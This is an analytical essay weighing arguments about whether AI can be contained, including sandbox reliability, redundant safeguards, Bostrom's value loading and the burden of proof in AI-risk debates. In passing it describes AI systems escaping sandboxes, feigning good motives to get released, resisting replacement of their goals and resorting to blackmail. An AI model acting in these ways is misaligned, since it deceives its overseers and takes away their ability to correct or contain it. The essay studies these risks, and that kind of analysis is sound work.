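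Porter's main objection is that Landry and Ellen have at best shown that control is difficult in practice, not that it is logically impossible. It is easy to describe a simple imaginary world in which an intelligent system does control all the effects that matter, so any impossibility must come from facts about our own world. Ellen replies that our world does contain such limits, because a system can control a smaller share of its own effects as it gains more parts. This in effect concedes Porter's point, since it relies on a fact about complex systems that people would have to establish by observation. Ellen adds that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI, which is correct, but a practical claim needs evidence about how quickly things go wrong.

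The third step also sets a stricter standard of control than safety requires. An epidemic ends if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, even if doctors can't trace every cough. Let R be the average number of copies that a harmful variant makes of itself before the system finds and removes it. If R is below one, each outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) copies, including the first. That is two copies if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. The system can miss most of a variant's effects and still keep R below one, as long as it recognizes the variant itself in time.

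Ellen answers this too, arguing that a system that removes the variants it can detect leaves behind those it can't, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. This is the best argument for the third step, and it works well against a monitor that looks for harmful effects. It works less well against one that compares each machine's code with an approved original and erases any difference, because that comparison catches even variants with subtle effects. The variant would have to arise in something the monitor doesn't compare, such as slight differences between chips, or in changes the system allows because it is supposed to learn. A machine that isn't allowed to learn anything new is easy to protect this way, but it would be much less useful.

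Porter also suggests massively redundant safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. If two independent safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and engineers repair any that fail, both fail in the same year with a probability of one in 10,000. Suppose the engineers add a third safeguard after a century, a fourth after two, and so on. The sum of all the yearly hazards is then

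100 × (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸ + …) ≈ 0.01,

so the chance that the safeguards never all fail together is about 99%.

Ellen objects that redundancy works in aircraft because their software stays the same, whereas AI would keep changing in ways the original safeguards were not designed to handle. One such change could defeat all the safeguards in the same year, and the calculation above would then be far too optimistic. *On Controllability of AI* adds that safety mechanisms often give attackers additional targets, so adding a safeguard may increase the total hazard.

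Several readers of Petillo's summary doubted that small errors must build up. One pointed out that people keep failure rates very low in many systems by running them well within their limits and keeping backups. A defender of the theory cited a Boeing plane that lost part of its fuselage in flight, even though two fatal crashes had already led to stricter controls. This shows that careful organizations leave gaps, often where nobody thought to look, but not that errors grow beyond control. The plane landed safely, and regulators grounded similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them. Landry and Ellen need cases in which correction falls further behind the errors the longer a system runs.

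Another reader suspected that any proof must assume infinite time, in which everything possible happens. Petillo denied that the argument assumes this. Also, not everything possible has to happen, even in infinite time. A failure that is possible every year may still never happen if its yearly probabilities add up to a finite number.

A third reader wondered what an AI that cared about people would do if it discovered that the theory was true. It might shut itself down, as people in its position might. Defenders replied that the AI might never have cared about people, or might stop caring before it discovered this. Those are real dangers, but the theory is supposed to hold even for an AI that starts with good goals. Such an AI could prevent the disaster by leaving the mines and chip factories to people, so that it never became self-sufficient.

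### What evidence would help

Most of the disagreement is about quantities that researchers could measure, at least on a small scale.

| Premise | Who needs it | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored goals keep their meaning | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | Whether an AI restored from a backup judges new cases as the original did |
| Copies and safeguards fail independently | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman; Porter | How often separately built systems turn out to share a flaw |
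| Harmful variants spread despite correction | Landry and Ellen | Whether R rises above one among programs that copy and retrain themselves |
| Control falls behind as systems grow | Landry and Ellen; Yampolskiy | Whether monitors miss a larger share of faults in larger systems |
| Machines' needs conflict with people's | Landry and Ellen | The cost of keeping heat and poisons inside automated mines and factories |

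Researchers could put a thousand self-copying programs in a sealed simulation with a fixed monitor, measure R for the most successful variants, and then repeat the experiment with a million programs and with a billion. The programs would need to learn as they ran, since error correction already works for exact copying. If R stayed near 0.5, that would count against the claim that control must fall behind. If R rose towards one, Landry and Ellen would have the kind of evidence their argument now lacks.

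Such an experiment would provide little evidence about chips, mines and factories, where unplanned variation is harder to detect. It also couldn't run long enough to measure a yearly hazard of one in a billion directly. Anyone assessing whether a constraint would last a million years would have to extrapolate from a few years' trend. But a hazard that starts at one in a million and doubles annually looks negligible for most of its first two decades.

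## Is containment worth having if it lasts only for a time?

Bostrom treats capability control as a short-term measure because people will at some point want to choose an AI's motives, according to *Superintelligence 20*, another set of notes from the reading group on his book. Containment gives them time to do that. Even if it has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 95% chance of lasting five years.

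### What the time is for

Developers would use the time for value loading, Bostrom's term for getting an AI to adopt the goals people want it to have. The timing is hard because a simple program cannot represent an idea such as fairness, while a superintelligence could understand it but might resist any change to its goals. Containment could lengthen the period between those two stages. In one of Bostrom's methods, motivational scaffolding, developers give the AI temporary goals, let it learn about the world, and then replace those goals with the ones they want. The AI would have a reason to prevent the replacement, so the developers would need to contain it at that stage.

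The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty. He argues that understanding ordinary morality is one of the easier problems in AI, and that an AI good at manipulating people would have to understand it. Developers could choose some admirable people who have died and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. One member of the reading group objected that the AI could rewrite the books about them. Davis is probably right about understanding, since today's language models can explain what most people consider wrong. But a con artist can understand morality and still ignore it, and Davis doesn't explain how to make an AI follow his instruction.

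Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a reason to think that time with a contained AI is worth more than the years before it exists. Once the AI exists, researchers are no longer limited to studying weaker systems. They can run it in a constrained environment, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". He assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, slower progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. If he is roughly right, containment that lasts two years could provide much of the benefit of containment that lasts twenty.

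For the plan to succeed, the box has to hold while researchers work on the AI, and they have to find a way to give it acceptable motives in that time. They also have to recognize when they have succeeded, and nobody else can release a dangerous AI before then. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of being met given that the earlier ones are, the plan has a 41% chance of succeeding. Recognizing success may be the hardest, because an AI that wants to get out has a reason to act as if its motives were already good.

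### Chalk for a doomed climber

A temporary barrier could also be worse than none. In *AI safety* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They argue that safety measures may do the same for AI:

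1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. Common Decency: we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They conclude that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures, but they don't object to sterilizing surgical instruments or locking front doors, because scalpels don't become more dangerous after they are cleaned and locks don't make burglars stronger.

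Suppose an AI would kill 10,000 people if it got out today, and that its power and the resulting deaths double every year. A sandbox holds it for some years before it gets out. The table gives the expected deaths in two cases. In the first, disaster is certain whenever the AI gets out. In the second, research during containment reduces the chance of disaster from 100% by a fixed proportion each year.

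| Years in the sandbox | Disaster certain | Chance falls by 40% a year | Chance falls by 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 320,000 | 25,000 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 10.2 million | 62,000 | 1,100 |

If disaster is certain, keeping the AI in the sandbox for five years adds 310,000 deaths. If the chance of disaster falls by 60% a year, the same delay saves about 6,700 lives. Between these cases, research can lower the chance of disaster but too slowly to offset the growing damage, so the delay still does harm. If the damage is multiplied by g each year and the chance of disaster by f, the expected loss is multiplied by gf, so delay helps only when gf is less than 1. When the damage doubles every year, the chance has to fall by more than half each year.

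But the damage can't double forever. At this rate it would reach the world's whole population in about twenty years, after which delay could not add to the deaths. So anyone who believes that an escaped superintelligence would kill everyone should welcome a box that holds it for ten years, even if the box is sure to fail afterwards, because people would have those ten years. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if the damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall might be fatal. They doubt that the damage from AI has one, since AI could also enslave and torture people.

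### Optimism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, holism and mitigation. Optimists reject Certain Failure. They have to claim that safety can improve faster than danger grows, as in the last column of the table. Expecting fewer disasters isn't enough, because a longer wait for the next disaster also makes that disaster worse.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. The first, "bottlenecking", is that every safety measure depends on people, regulators or physical switches, whose reliability is limited. The second, the "perfection barrier", is that safety requires precision that is increasingly hard to improve, just as hitting the inner tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Doing damage takes no such precision. The third, "equilibrium fluctuation", applies if developers use the AI itself to improve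 safety. If its abilities to protect and to harm grow together, the ability to harm will sometimes be ahead, and the later this first happens, the greater the disaster.

Bottlenecking is a serious problem for a barrier with no end date. Suppose the chance of disaster falls by 60% a year but can never go below 1%, because people make mistakes. Expected deaths then reach their lowest point, about 3,300, after five years. They rise to 6,400 after six years and 12,800 after seven, which is worse than having no sandbox. Containment can therefore be useful even if its reliability is limited, but that limit restricts how long people should rely on it.

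The dartboard analogy fits a human gatekeeper trying to resist persuasion reasonably well, but it fits digital error correction poorly, because extra copies make near-perfection easy to achieve. Still, few barriers consist only of software. Fluctuations take time to produce a disaster, so they are less likely to produce one if containment only has to last a short time.

### Holism

Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but argue that we should judge them by their effect on the whole future. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Doing so makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000, so we should save it.

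They agree about this case but reply that AI is less predictable. The village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself. If that warning would raise the town's chance of escaping by more than one in fifteen, saving the village would lead to more deaths, on average, than it prevented. Making AI look safe could also attract investment and bring the final disaster forward.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful systems. Sterri and Skjelbred object in *Automation and Its Discontents* that people may dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one may come too late. They add that there may be no warning if a dangerous AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for an uncertain benefit.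 Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they propose only preparing to turn an accident into effective policy, not causing or allowing one.

Containment can provide some of these warnings without the deaths. For example, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence after an agent had escaped from a training sandbox. An escape that people notice and stop is a near-accident, and without a sandbox there would have been no escape to notice.

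Another kind of holist hopes people will learn from one failure how to prevent the next. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if using chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This doesn't follow if what climbers learn from one fall makes the next less likely. Bottlenecking is a better reply, because institutions may learn more slowly than AI improves.

A holist may also think that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative, but Bostrom has since attempted the calculation. He assumes that successful superintelligence would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it at once would then give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40. The calculation counts only people alive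 today and leaves out the generations that extinction would prevent, and the figure of 1,400 years is a guess. Even on these assumptions, Bostrom finds a short pause between building superintelligence and fully deploying it worthwhile in many of his models.

### Mitigation

Mitigators accept that containment will fail and try to limit the harm. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures, such as giving an antiviral drug to someone whom an AI is about to infect. But they think mitigation won't do much against a final catastrophe, because harm can be much harder to undo than to cause. They point out that throwing a rock into a pond is easy while cancelling the ripples takes extremely precise work, and that nobody can bring back the dead.

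The pond is a good analogy for repairing damage but not for limiting it in advance. If a ship is holed in a collision, its bulkheads keep the water in one compartment, wherever the hole is. Similarly, an AI that breaks out of its sandbox can do less harm if the computer has no network connection.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that mitigation can backfire by changing when failures happen, even if the average date stays the same. In the earlier example, a disaster that is certain to come in year five kills 320,000 people. If it is equally likely to come immediately or in year ten, the average date is still year five, but expected deaths exceed 5 million. The argument holds when damage grows this steeply, though a measure that made the date more predictable would reduce expected deaths.

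Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to a cliff may be worth having even if they let a climber get higher and so fall from a greater height, because she can also grab them as she falls. They also list containment among the mitigation strategies. A box with several layers works much like the handles, because it delays an escape and limits what the AI can do after getting through the first layer.

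### Which premise carries the conclusion?

The argument depends mainly on Getting Worse, which together with Comparison is almost enough for the conclusion. In the careful version that Cappelen and colleagues give in a footnote, whichever action leads to a higher expected fall also leads to a worse expected world. The village and the handles are both counterexamples to Getting Worse, since in each case a worse or higher first failure goes with a better expected outcome.

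Getting Worse is plausible only if Certain Failure is true. If the climber might reach the top, chalk could be good for her even if it made any fall worse, because it makes a fall less likely. The arguments given for Certain Failure mostly concern the long run, in which AI grows without limit and rare lapses eventually happen. They give much less reason to think that a particular sandbox will fail within two years.

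Two of the three philosophers are also more cautious elsewhere. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) criticizes *AI Survival Stories* for not supporting its claim that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they meant their challenges only to lower the probability that alignment (giving AI goals compatible with human survival) will succeed, not to prove that it will fail. A disaster that kills 10,000 people is more likely than the end of humanity, but it still isn't certain.

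The argument that a later containment failure would be worse than an earlier one assumes that developers will use the period of safety to build a stronger AI. They can make that assumption false by keeping an AI in a sandbox and holding its power fixed, in which case a later failure is no worse. The argument is therefore strongest against a company that treats each year without an escape as permission to train a more powerful AI for the same sandbox. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their conclusion could support restrictions on hardware or a ban on some research, which would limit how powerful AI becomes.

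### When the constraint runs out

A temporary constraint should therefore come with a stated range of capability, such as "for AI that cannot find new flaws in this operating system". If nobody can measure the relevant ability reliably, an expiry date can be used instead, but it is a poor substitute when progress is fast. A sandbox approved for five years would end up holding an AI 32 times as powerful as the first one if AI doubled in power every year, and 1,024 times as powerful if it doubled every six months.

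When the limit is reached, a sensible default is to follow Dalrymple and colleagues' rule for expiring approvals and either verify again or shut the AI down. If reaching the limit meant release, an AI that wanted to get out would only have to wait.

Bostrom's model of testing suggests how to decide when to release an AI. It assumes that the chance the AI would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The AI fails each test with a probability equal to that chance. One pass lowers the average to about 20%, and a second to about 12%, even if the AI doesn't change. Basing release on such results works better than setting any fixed date, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on a failure. But if the AI can recognize the tests, the estimate should stay at 50%.

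The plan also has to cover what happens outside the sandbox. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* concludes that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, but mentions the danger of "overhangs", in which progress builds up and then harms a society that hasn't adapted to it. Developers could release abilities gradually, or test the next, stronger AI with one whose motives they have come to trust. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne regard the second method, scalable oversight, as an open empirical challenge. If scalable oversight isn't ready when the sandbox reaches its limit, the company needs to be able to switch the AI off, so hospitals and power grids must not already depend on it.

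## Who has to prove what in an argument about AI risk?

When a sandbox reaches its limit, the company that runs it may say that nobody has shown its AI to be dangerous, and critics may say that nobody has shown it to be safe. Both can be right, but each side may claim to win by default because it thinks the other has the burden of proof.

"Burden of proof" can refer to different duties. In a debate, whoever asserts something has to support it. In an inquiry, people start from a reasonable probability and adjust it as evidence comes in, so nobody wins by default. In a decision, people have to act before they know the answer, so the burden depends on which mistake would do more harm.

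### Debate, inquiry and decision

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) examines an example of a debate from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A property owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and a critic advises against it. The investor will pay only if he is convinced the project is profitable. If he stays in doubt, he keeps his money, and the critic wins without having to prove anything. The owner therefore bears what Wigmore called the "risk of nonpersuasion".

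Lawyers call this the burden of persuasion, and it stays with one side throughout a trial. The burden of production, which is the duty to offer some evidence on a particular point, can pass back and forth. If the owner quotes a town planner who expects prices to rise, the critic needs an answer. If the critic replies that the planner is the owner's brother-in-law, the owner needs another expert.

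The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford think that writers on everyday argument borrowed these ideas from law too hastily. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. People who only want to know whether something is true can become a little more or less confident without reaching a verdict. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends the comparison by arguing that legal and everyday arguments share an underlying structure. That is true of Wigmore's investor, who must decide whether to pay, but much less true of two scientists comparing estimates.

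In an inquiry, it is more useful to talk about priors. A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence. Bayes's rule then gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × (how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true).

Suppose Ada thinks there is a 1% chance that a sandbox will fail this year, and Ben thinks there is a 50% chance. An audit then finds a flaw that is ten times as common in sandboxes that go on to fail as in those that don't. Ada's odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%, and Ben's rise from 1:1 to 10:1, about 91%. Both have reasoned correctly, so they need to discuss their starting estimates. If Ada just says that the burden of proof is on Ben, he has nothing to examine, but if she says that only one in a hundred similar sandboxes has failed, he can ask whether any of those held an AI as capable as this one.

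The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how strong the evidence for a scientific hypothesis should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves this. The philosopher Heather Douglas, quoted in *Inductive Risk*, likewise wants scientists to weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

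Some of Rudner's opponents said that scientists only need to report a probability and can let others decide whether it is high enough. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. This is a fair point, but the division of labour is still useful. If an evaluator reports a 3% chance that an AI will escape, the people who would suffer the harm can decide whether 3% is acceptable.

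Debates often start while people are making a decision. For example, two cyclists at a fork have to choose a path, and at first neither has anything to prove. If one says there is construction on the left-hand path, she has made a factual claim and should support it. But if she can't, that doesn't show the path is clear. If the right-hand path takes only a minute longer and the construction might include an unlit trench, they should go right even if the evidence of construction is quite weak.

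### Must someone prove that control is possible?

In *I'm an AI expert*, a 2023 article for The Hill, Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who claim that the problem of controlling AI is solvable. He says that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that it is solvable in principle. He also says that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they spend resources on it, and that partial safety is no use when extinction is possible.

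Computer scientists have worked on problems without first proving that they could be solved. They built compilers and verified operating systems even though they knew that no program can check all software. The usual way to prove that a problem is solvable is to solve it, so researchers who waited for a proof before starting work might never get one.

Yampolskiy applies the same burden of proof to research on controlling artificial general intelligence and to developing it. If a research project fails, its sponsors lose their money, but he thinks a failure to control the AI could kill everyone. By Rudner's reasoning, a company that wants to run such an AI should therefore need much stronger evidence than a researcher who wants to study how to confine it. Yampolskiy may not disagree, since the same article supports a major AI safety effort.

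He also needs to support his own claim, in Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, that "no version of human control over AI is achievable". The lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't establish this. Fermat's Last Theorem was true in 1990, when nobody had a proof of it. His paradox of an AI that is told to disobey shows only that no system can follow every order, and the impossibility theorems about checking programs don't rule out every kind of containment. In the article for The Hill, he says more carefully that nobody knows whether the control problem is solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partially solvable, which would mean that nobody is yet entitled to say control is impossible.

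### Must someone prove that AI is dangerous?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the burden on those who predict catastrophe. In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because an AI is no more alive than a toaster and has no goals. He asks what hypothesis the people who fear this are testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was close. He says they mostly just reply that he can't prove it won't happen, which he thinks is far too little to justify their proposals. He says these range from restrictions on AI to airstrikes on data centres.

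Andreessen is right that being unable to rule something out is not evidence for it. He is also right to demand strong evidence from anyone who proposes airstrikes, which would kill people and might start a war. But he makes confident claims too, including that AI will not destroy the world. His comparison of AI to a toaster doesn't support this, because a machine can pursue a goal without being alive, as chess programs do. His claim is also hard to test, because only a disaster could refute it.

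Some critics argue that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, the writer David Shapiro (daveshap) applies this maxim to the claim that AI will probably kill everyone. Bayes's rule supports the maxim. If a claim starts with odds of one in a million, the evidence has to be a million times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false to make the odds even.

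The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is difficult to apply here because it isn't clear which claims are extraordinary. It would be extraordinary if AI killed everyone, but also if people kept control forever of something far more intelligent than they are. The maxim sets a standard for believing a claim, which can be higher than the standard for acting on it. Someone who says AI will probably kill everyone needs much more evidence than someone who says there is at least a 1% chance, but a 1% chance may be enough to justify waiting.

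Critics also have to support their claims about the effects of the debate. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, partly by attracting hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the worry.

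### What does a missing proof tell us?

"I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong" is an argument from ignorance. Such arguments are sometimes reasonable. If you search a small room for an elephant and don't find one, you can conclude that there isn't one. How much you learn from finding nothing depends on how likely you were to find the thing if it had been there.

Suppose we start with even odds that some method of permanently controlling superintelligence exists, and that researchers would have found it by now with probability d if it did. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that it exists is

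(1 − d) / (2 − d).

We can start with a 50% probability that a method for permanently containing advanced AI exists, and call d the chance that researchers would have found it by now if it did. Their failure to find one lowers the probability to 9% if d is 90%, but only to 47% if d is 10%. Researchers have never had a superintelligence to experiment on, so d is probably small and their failure tells us little.

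The same reasoning applies to the lack of proof that AI is dangerous. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls doctors who looked for studies of whether the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had done one, so they announced there was no evidence and told people to relax. Tests of today's AI provide more evidence than those doctors had, but they can't detect abilities that only later systems will have.

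People can easily demand proof from only one side of an argument about AI risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2017) describes a seminar at which two colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, attacked the idea that people might build superintelligence by 2100. They dismissed the evidence as showing "mere logical possibility", and Häggström says that in effect only an actual superintelligence would have satisfied them. He then imagines an opponent who makes the opposite demand and takes the arrival of superintelligence for granted unless doubters can identify an insurmountable obstacle to building it. Häggström considers both demands arbitrary and would treat the two hypotheses alike.

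Häggström's test of imagining the opposite demand also works for containment. "Show me the proof that your box will hold, or I'll assume it will fail" is no better a guide to the truth than "Show me how the AI will get out, or I'll assume it can't".

Alexander sees a related mistake in the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that nobody can foresee the results of a technology as radical as AI, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that we should therefore go ahead with it. Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what it would do, but we wouldn't conclude that it was harmless. We also couldn't list a hundred things the aliens might do and give each a 1% chance, because the possibilities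 may not be equally likely, and we could make the list as long as we liked.

Alexander's own rule has a similar flaw. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. But you would be just as uncertain about "bloxors are greeblic and heavy" and "bloxors are greeblic and not heavy". If each of these had a probability of 50%, the probability that bloxors are greeblic would be 100%, not 50%. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, so people have to give reasons for the one they choose.

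People often choose a prior by looking at similar cases, but they disagree about which cases are similar. Alexander points out that about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have not killed humanity, which suggests that AI won't either. But he also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests that AI will replace humans. Neither comparison is very good, because most inventions can't make plans and fossils seldom show why an early human species died out.

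Comparing AI with past inventions still gives a higher risk than optimists might expect. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a hundred harmless inventions in a row should estimate a 1/102 chance, or about 1%, that the next one will be a disaster. We should probably start with a lower estimate for an ordinary invention, such as a new kind of zip, but the record alone can't justify a much lower number for AI.

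### Is disaster the default?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if developers build superintelligence at the present level of knowledge, it will have drives only loosely related to what the developers intended, and everyone will predictably die. They don't ask developers for a mathematical proof of safety. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, and that they approve of society taking justified risks. They compare the danger to a car heading for a cliff, rather than a car with faulty seat belts.

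They therefore have to show that there is a cliff. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual case in steps, which come down to these:

1. People can't specify exactly what they want an AI to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, an AI is likely to seek survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal.
3. An AI that improves itself could become far more intelligent than people in a short time.
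4. It would resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.
5. A superintelligence would win that contest.

If each step of a five-step argument has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole argument has a 33% chance of being true. At 50% per step, that falls to 3%. For the whole argument to reach 95%, each step would need about 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of their conclusion, so they need very good evidence for every step, or several independent routes to the same disaster.

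Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that this evidence is missing. They point out that the book relies heavily on parables. Its online appendix does list real incidents, including an AI that resorted to blackmail and one that praised Hitler, as signs that AI has alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that these behaviours are recognizably human, and rare. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't count friendly behaviour as evidence of friendly motives, because developers train AI to act that way. Barnett and his co-authors object that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

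Their complaint about evidence is partly right. If bad behaviour would make us more worried, good behaviour has to make us less worried. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an AI has dangerous motives and a 40% chance that it will misbehave in a test. If misbehaviour would raise the first estimate to 80%, good behaviour must lower it to 30%, because 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a dangerous AI would also behave well in the test, but then they should expect good behaviour and learn little from it. They can't treat every result as support for their theory.

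The cookie argument is weaker, because we know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, and we have no such experience of superintelligence. Whether bad behaviour is human or alien also matters less than Barnett and colleagues suggest, since a superintelligence with a human tyrant's motives would be dangerous enough.

They make a positive claim of their own, that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, observing problems and fixing them. They cite OpenAI's models, which became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. They say Microsoft is in that position now. A long middle stage would be good news, but they need to show that its warnings will be clear enough and that people will act on them. A record of fixing chatbots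 doesn't show this, because the harm those chatbots did, though sometimes serious, never stopped their developers from trying again.

To make the case that companies should wait, Yudkowsky and Soares only have to show that the risk of disaster outweighs the gain. They try to show that disaster is nearly certain, which is more than this practical argument requires.

### How likely is too likely?

Suppose a company must decide whether to launch an advanced AI now or wait. Let p be the probability of disaster if it launches. Let B be the gain from launching if the AI is safe, and L the loss from launching if it isn't, both compared with waiting. The expected benefit of launching is

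(1 − p)B − pL.

This is positive when B is greater than p(B + L), so the company should launch only if

p < B / (B + L).

Rudner's examples show how the rule works. If a manufacturer earns $500 by shipping a batch of belt buckles and would lose $1,000 if they were defective, it can accept a risk of up to 33% (500/1,500). If it earns $10,000 from a batch of a drug and would do $10 million of harm if the batch were poisonous, it can accept a risk of only about 0.1%.

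| Loss compared with gain | Highest acceptable probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 9% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.1% |
| 1 million times as large | 0.0001% |

In practice, the rule's threshold determines who has the burden of proof. At 0.1%, a company with little evidence about whether its AI is safe should not launch it, while critics need substantial evidence to stop a launch if the threshold is 50% or more.

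In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, says the stakes are so high that we need very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. If AI might quickly double life expectancy but might also kill everyone, he would rather slow down and find a cure for cancer a bit later.

### What the alternative to launching is

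Bostrom's figures give a very different result. He puts remaining life at 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Compared with never launching, B is therefore 1,360 years per person and L is 40, which gives his limit of 97%. But a company rarely has to choose between launching now and never launching.

Suppose the company could wait one year and would then know for certain whether the AI was safe. About 0.75% of people die each year, and on Bostrom's figures each would miss about 1,400 years of life, so a year's delay would take away an average of about 10 years of life per living person. B falls to 10, because people would get the other benefits anyway. L is still 40, because the company would cancel the AI if it turned out to be dangerous. The threshold falls from 97% to 10/50, or 20%.

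Both figures leave out future generations. If we count them, L could easily be a thousand times B, or 10,000 years of life for each person alive now, which equals 125 future people living 80 years each. The threshold would then be about 0.1%. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters if future people never exist, so the dispute over the threshold is partly about values.

Waiting can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk, even though it seldom brings certainty. On Bostrom's figures, each percentage point of risk takes away 14 years of life per living person. A year of research that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would save a little more than the 10 years lost to the delay. If the company learned nothing and reduced no risk in that year, the delay would only cause more deaths.

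Waiting can also be dangerous. A government that enforced a pause by bombing data centres could start a war. A company may also fear that a less careful rival will launch first. If the rival's AI has a 10% chance of causing disaster and the company's has 5%, launching first could halve the danger, provided that it stopped the rival from launching. If two companies with 5% risks both launch for this reason, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%. So a company that relies on this argument should have to support its claims about what the rival will do.

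### When people disagree about the probability

To apply the rule, we need a value for p, and estimates vary widely. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33% and mentions a survey in which the typical AI researcher put it at 5 to 10%. Andreessen considers the idea a superstition. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Andreessen is right and the risk is zero, and a 10% chance that Alexander's estimate is right. The average is then 3.3%, which is 33 times a threshold of 0.1%. To get below that threshold, we would have to give Alexander's estimate less than a 0.3% chance of being right.

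Cowen mocks a "nine-part argument" for doom, and long arguments do deserve suspicion. Still, if each of nine steps has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a 13% chance. Finding a doubtful step is usually enough to win a debate against someone who claims to be certain, but not to justify a launch when the risk threshold is 0.1%.

The large loss in the formula creates its own problem. Anyone can describe a catastrophe so terrible that a tiny chance of it outweighs every benefit, and someone else can describe an equally terrible one that only AI could prevent. Dubhashi raised this objection with Häggström, saying that he also ignored the chance that a black hole would appear at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and destroy the world. He asked whether we must calculate the probability of every crazy scenario before saying other things are more pressing.

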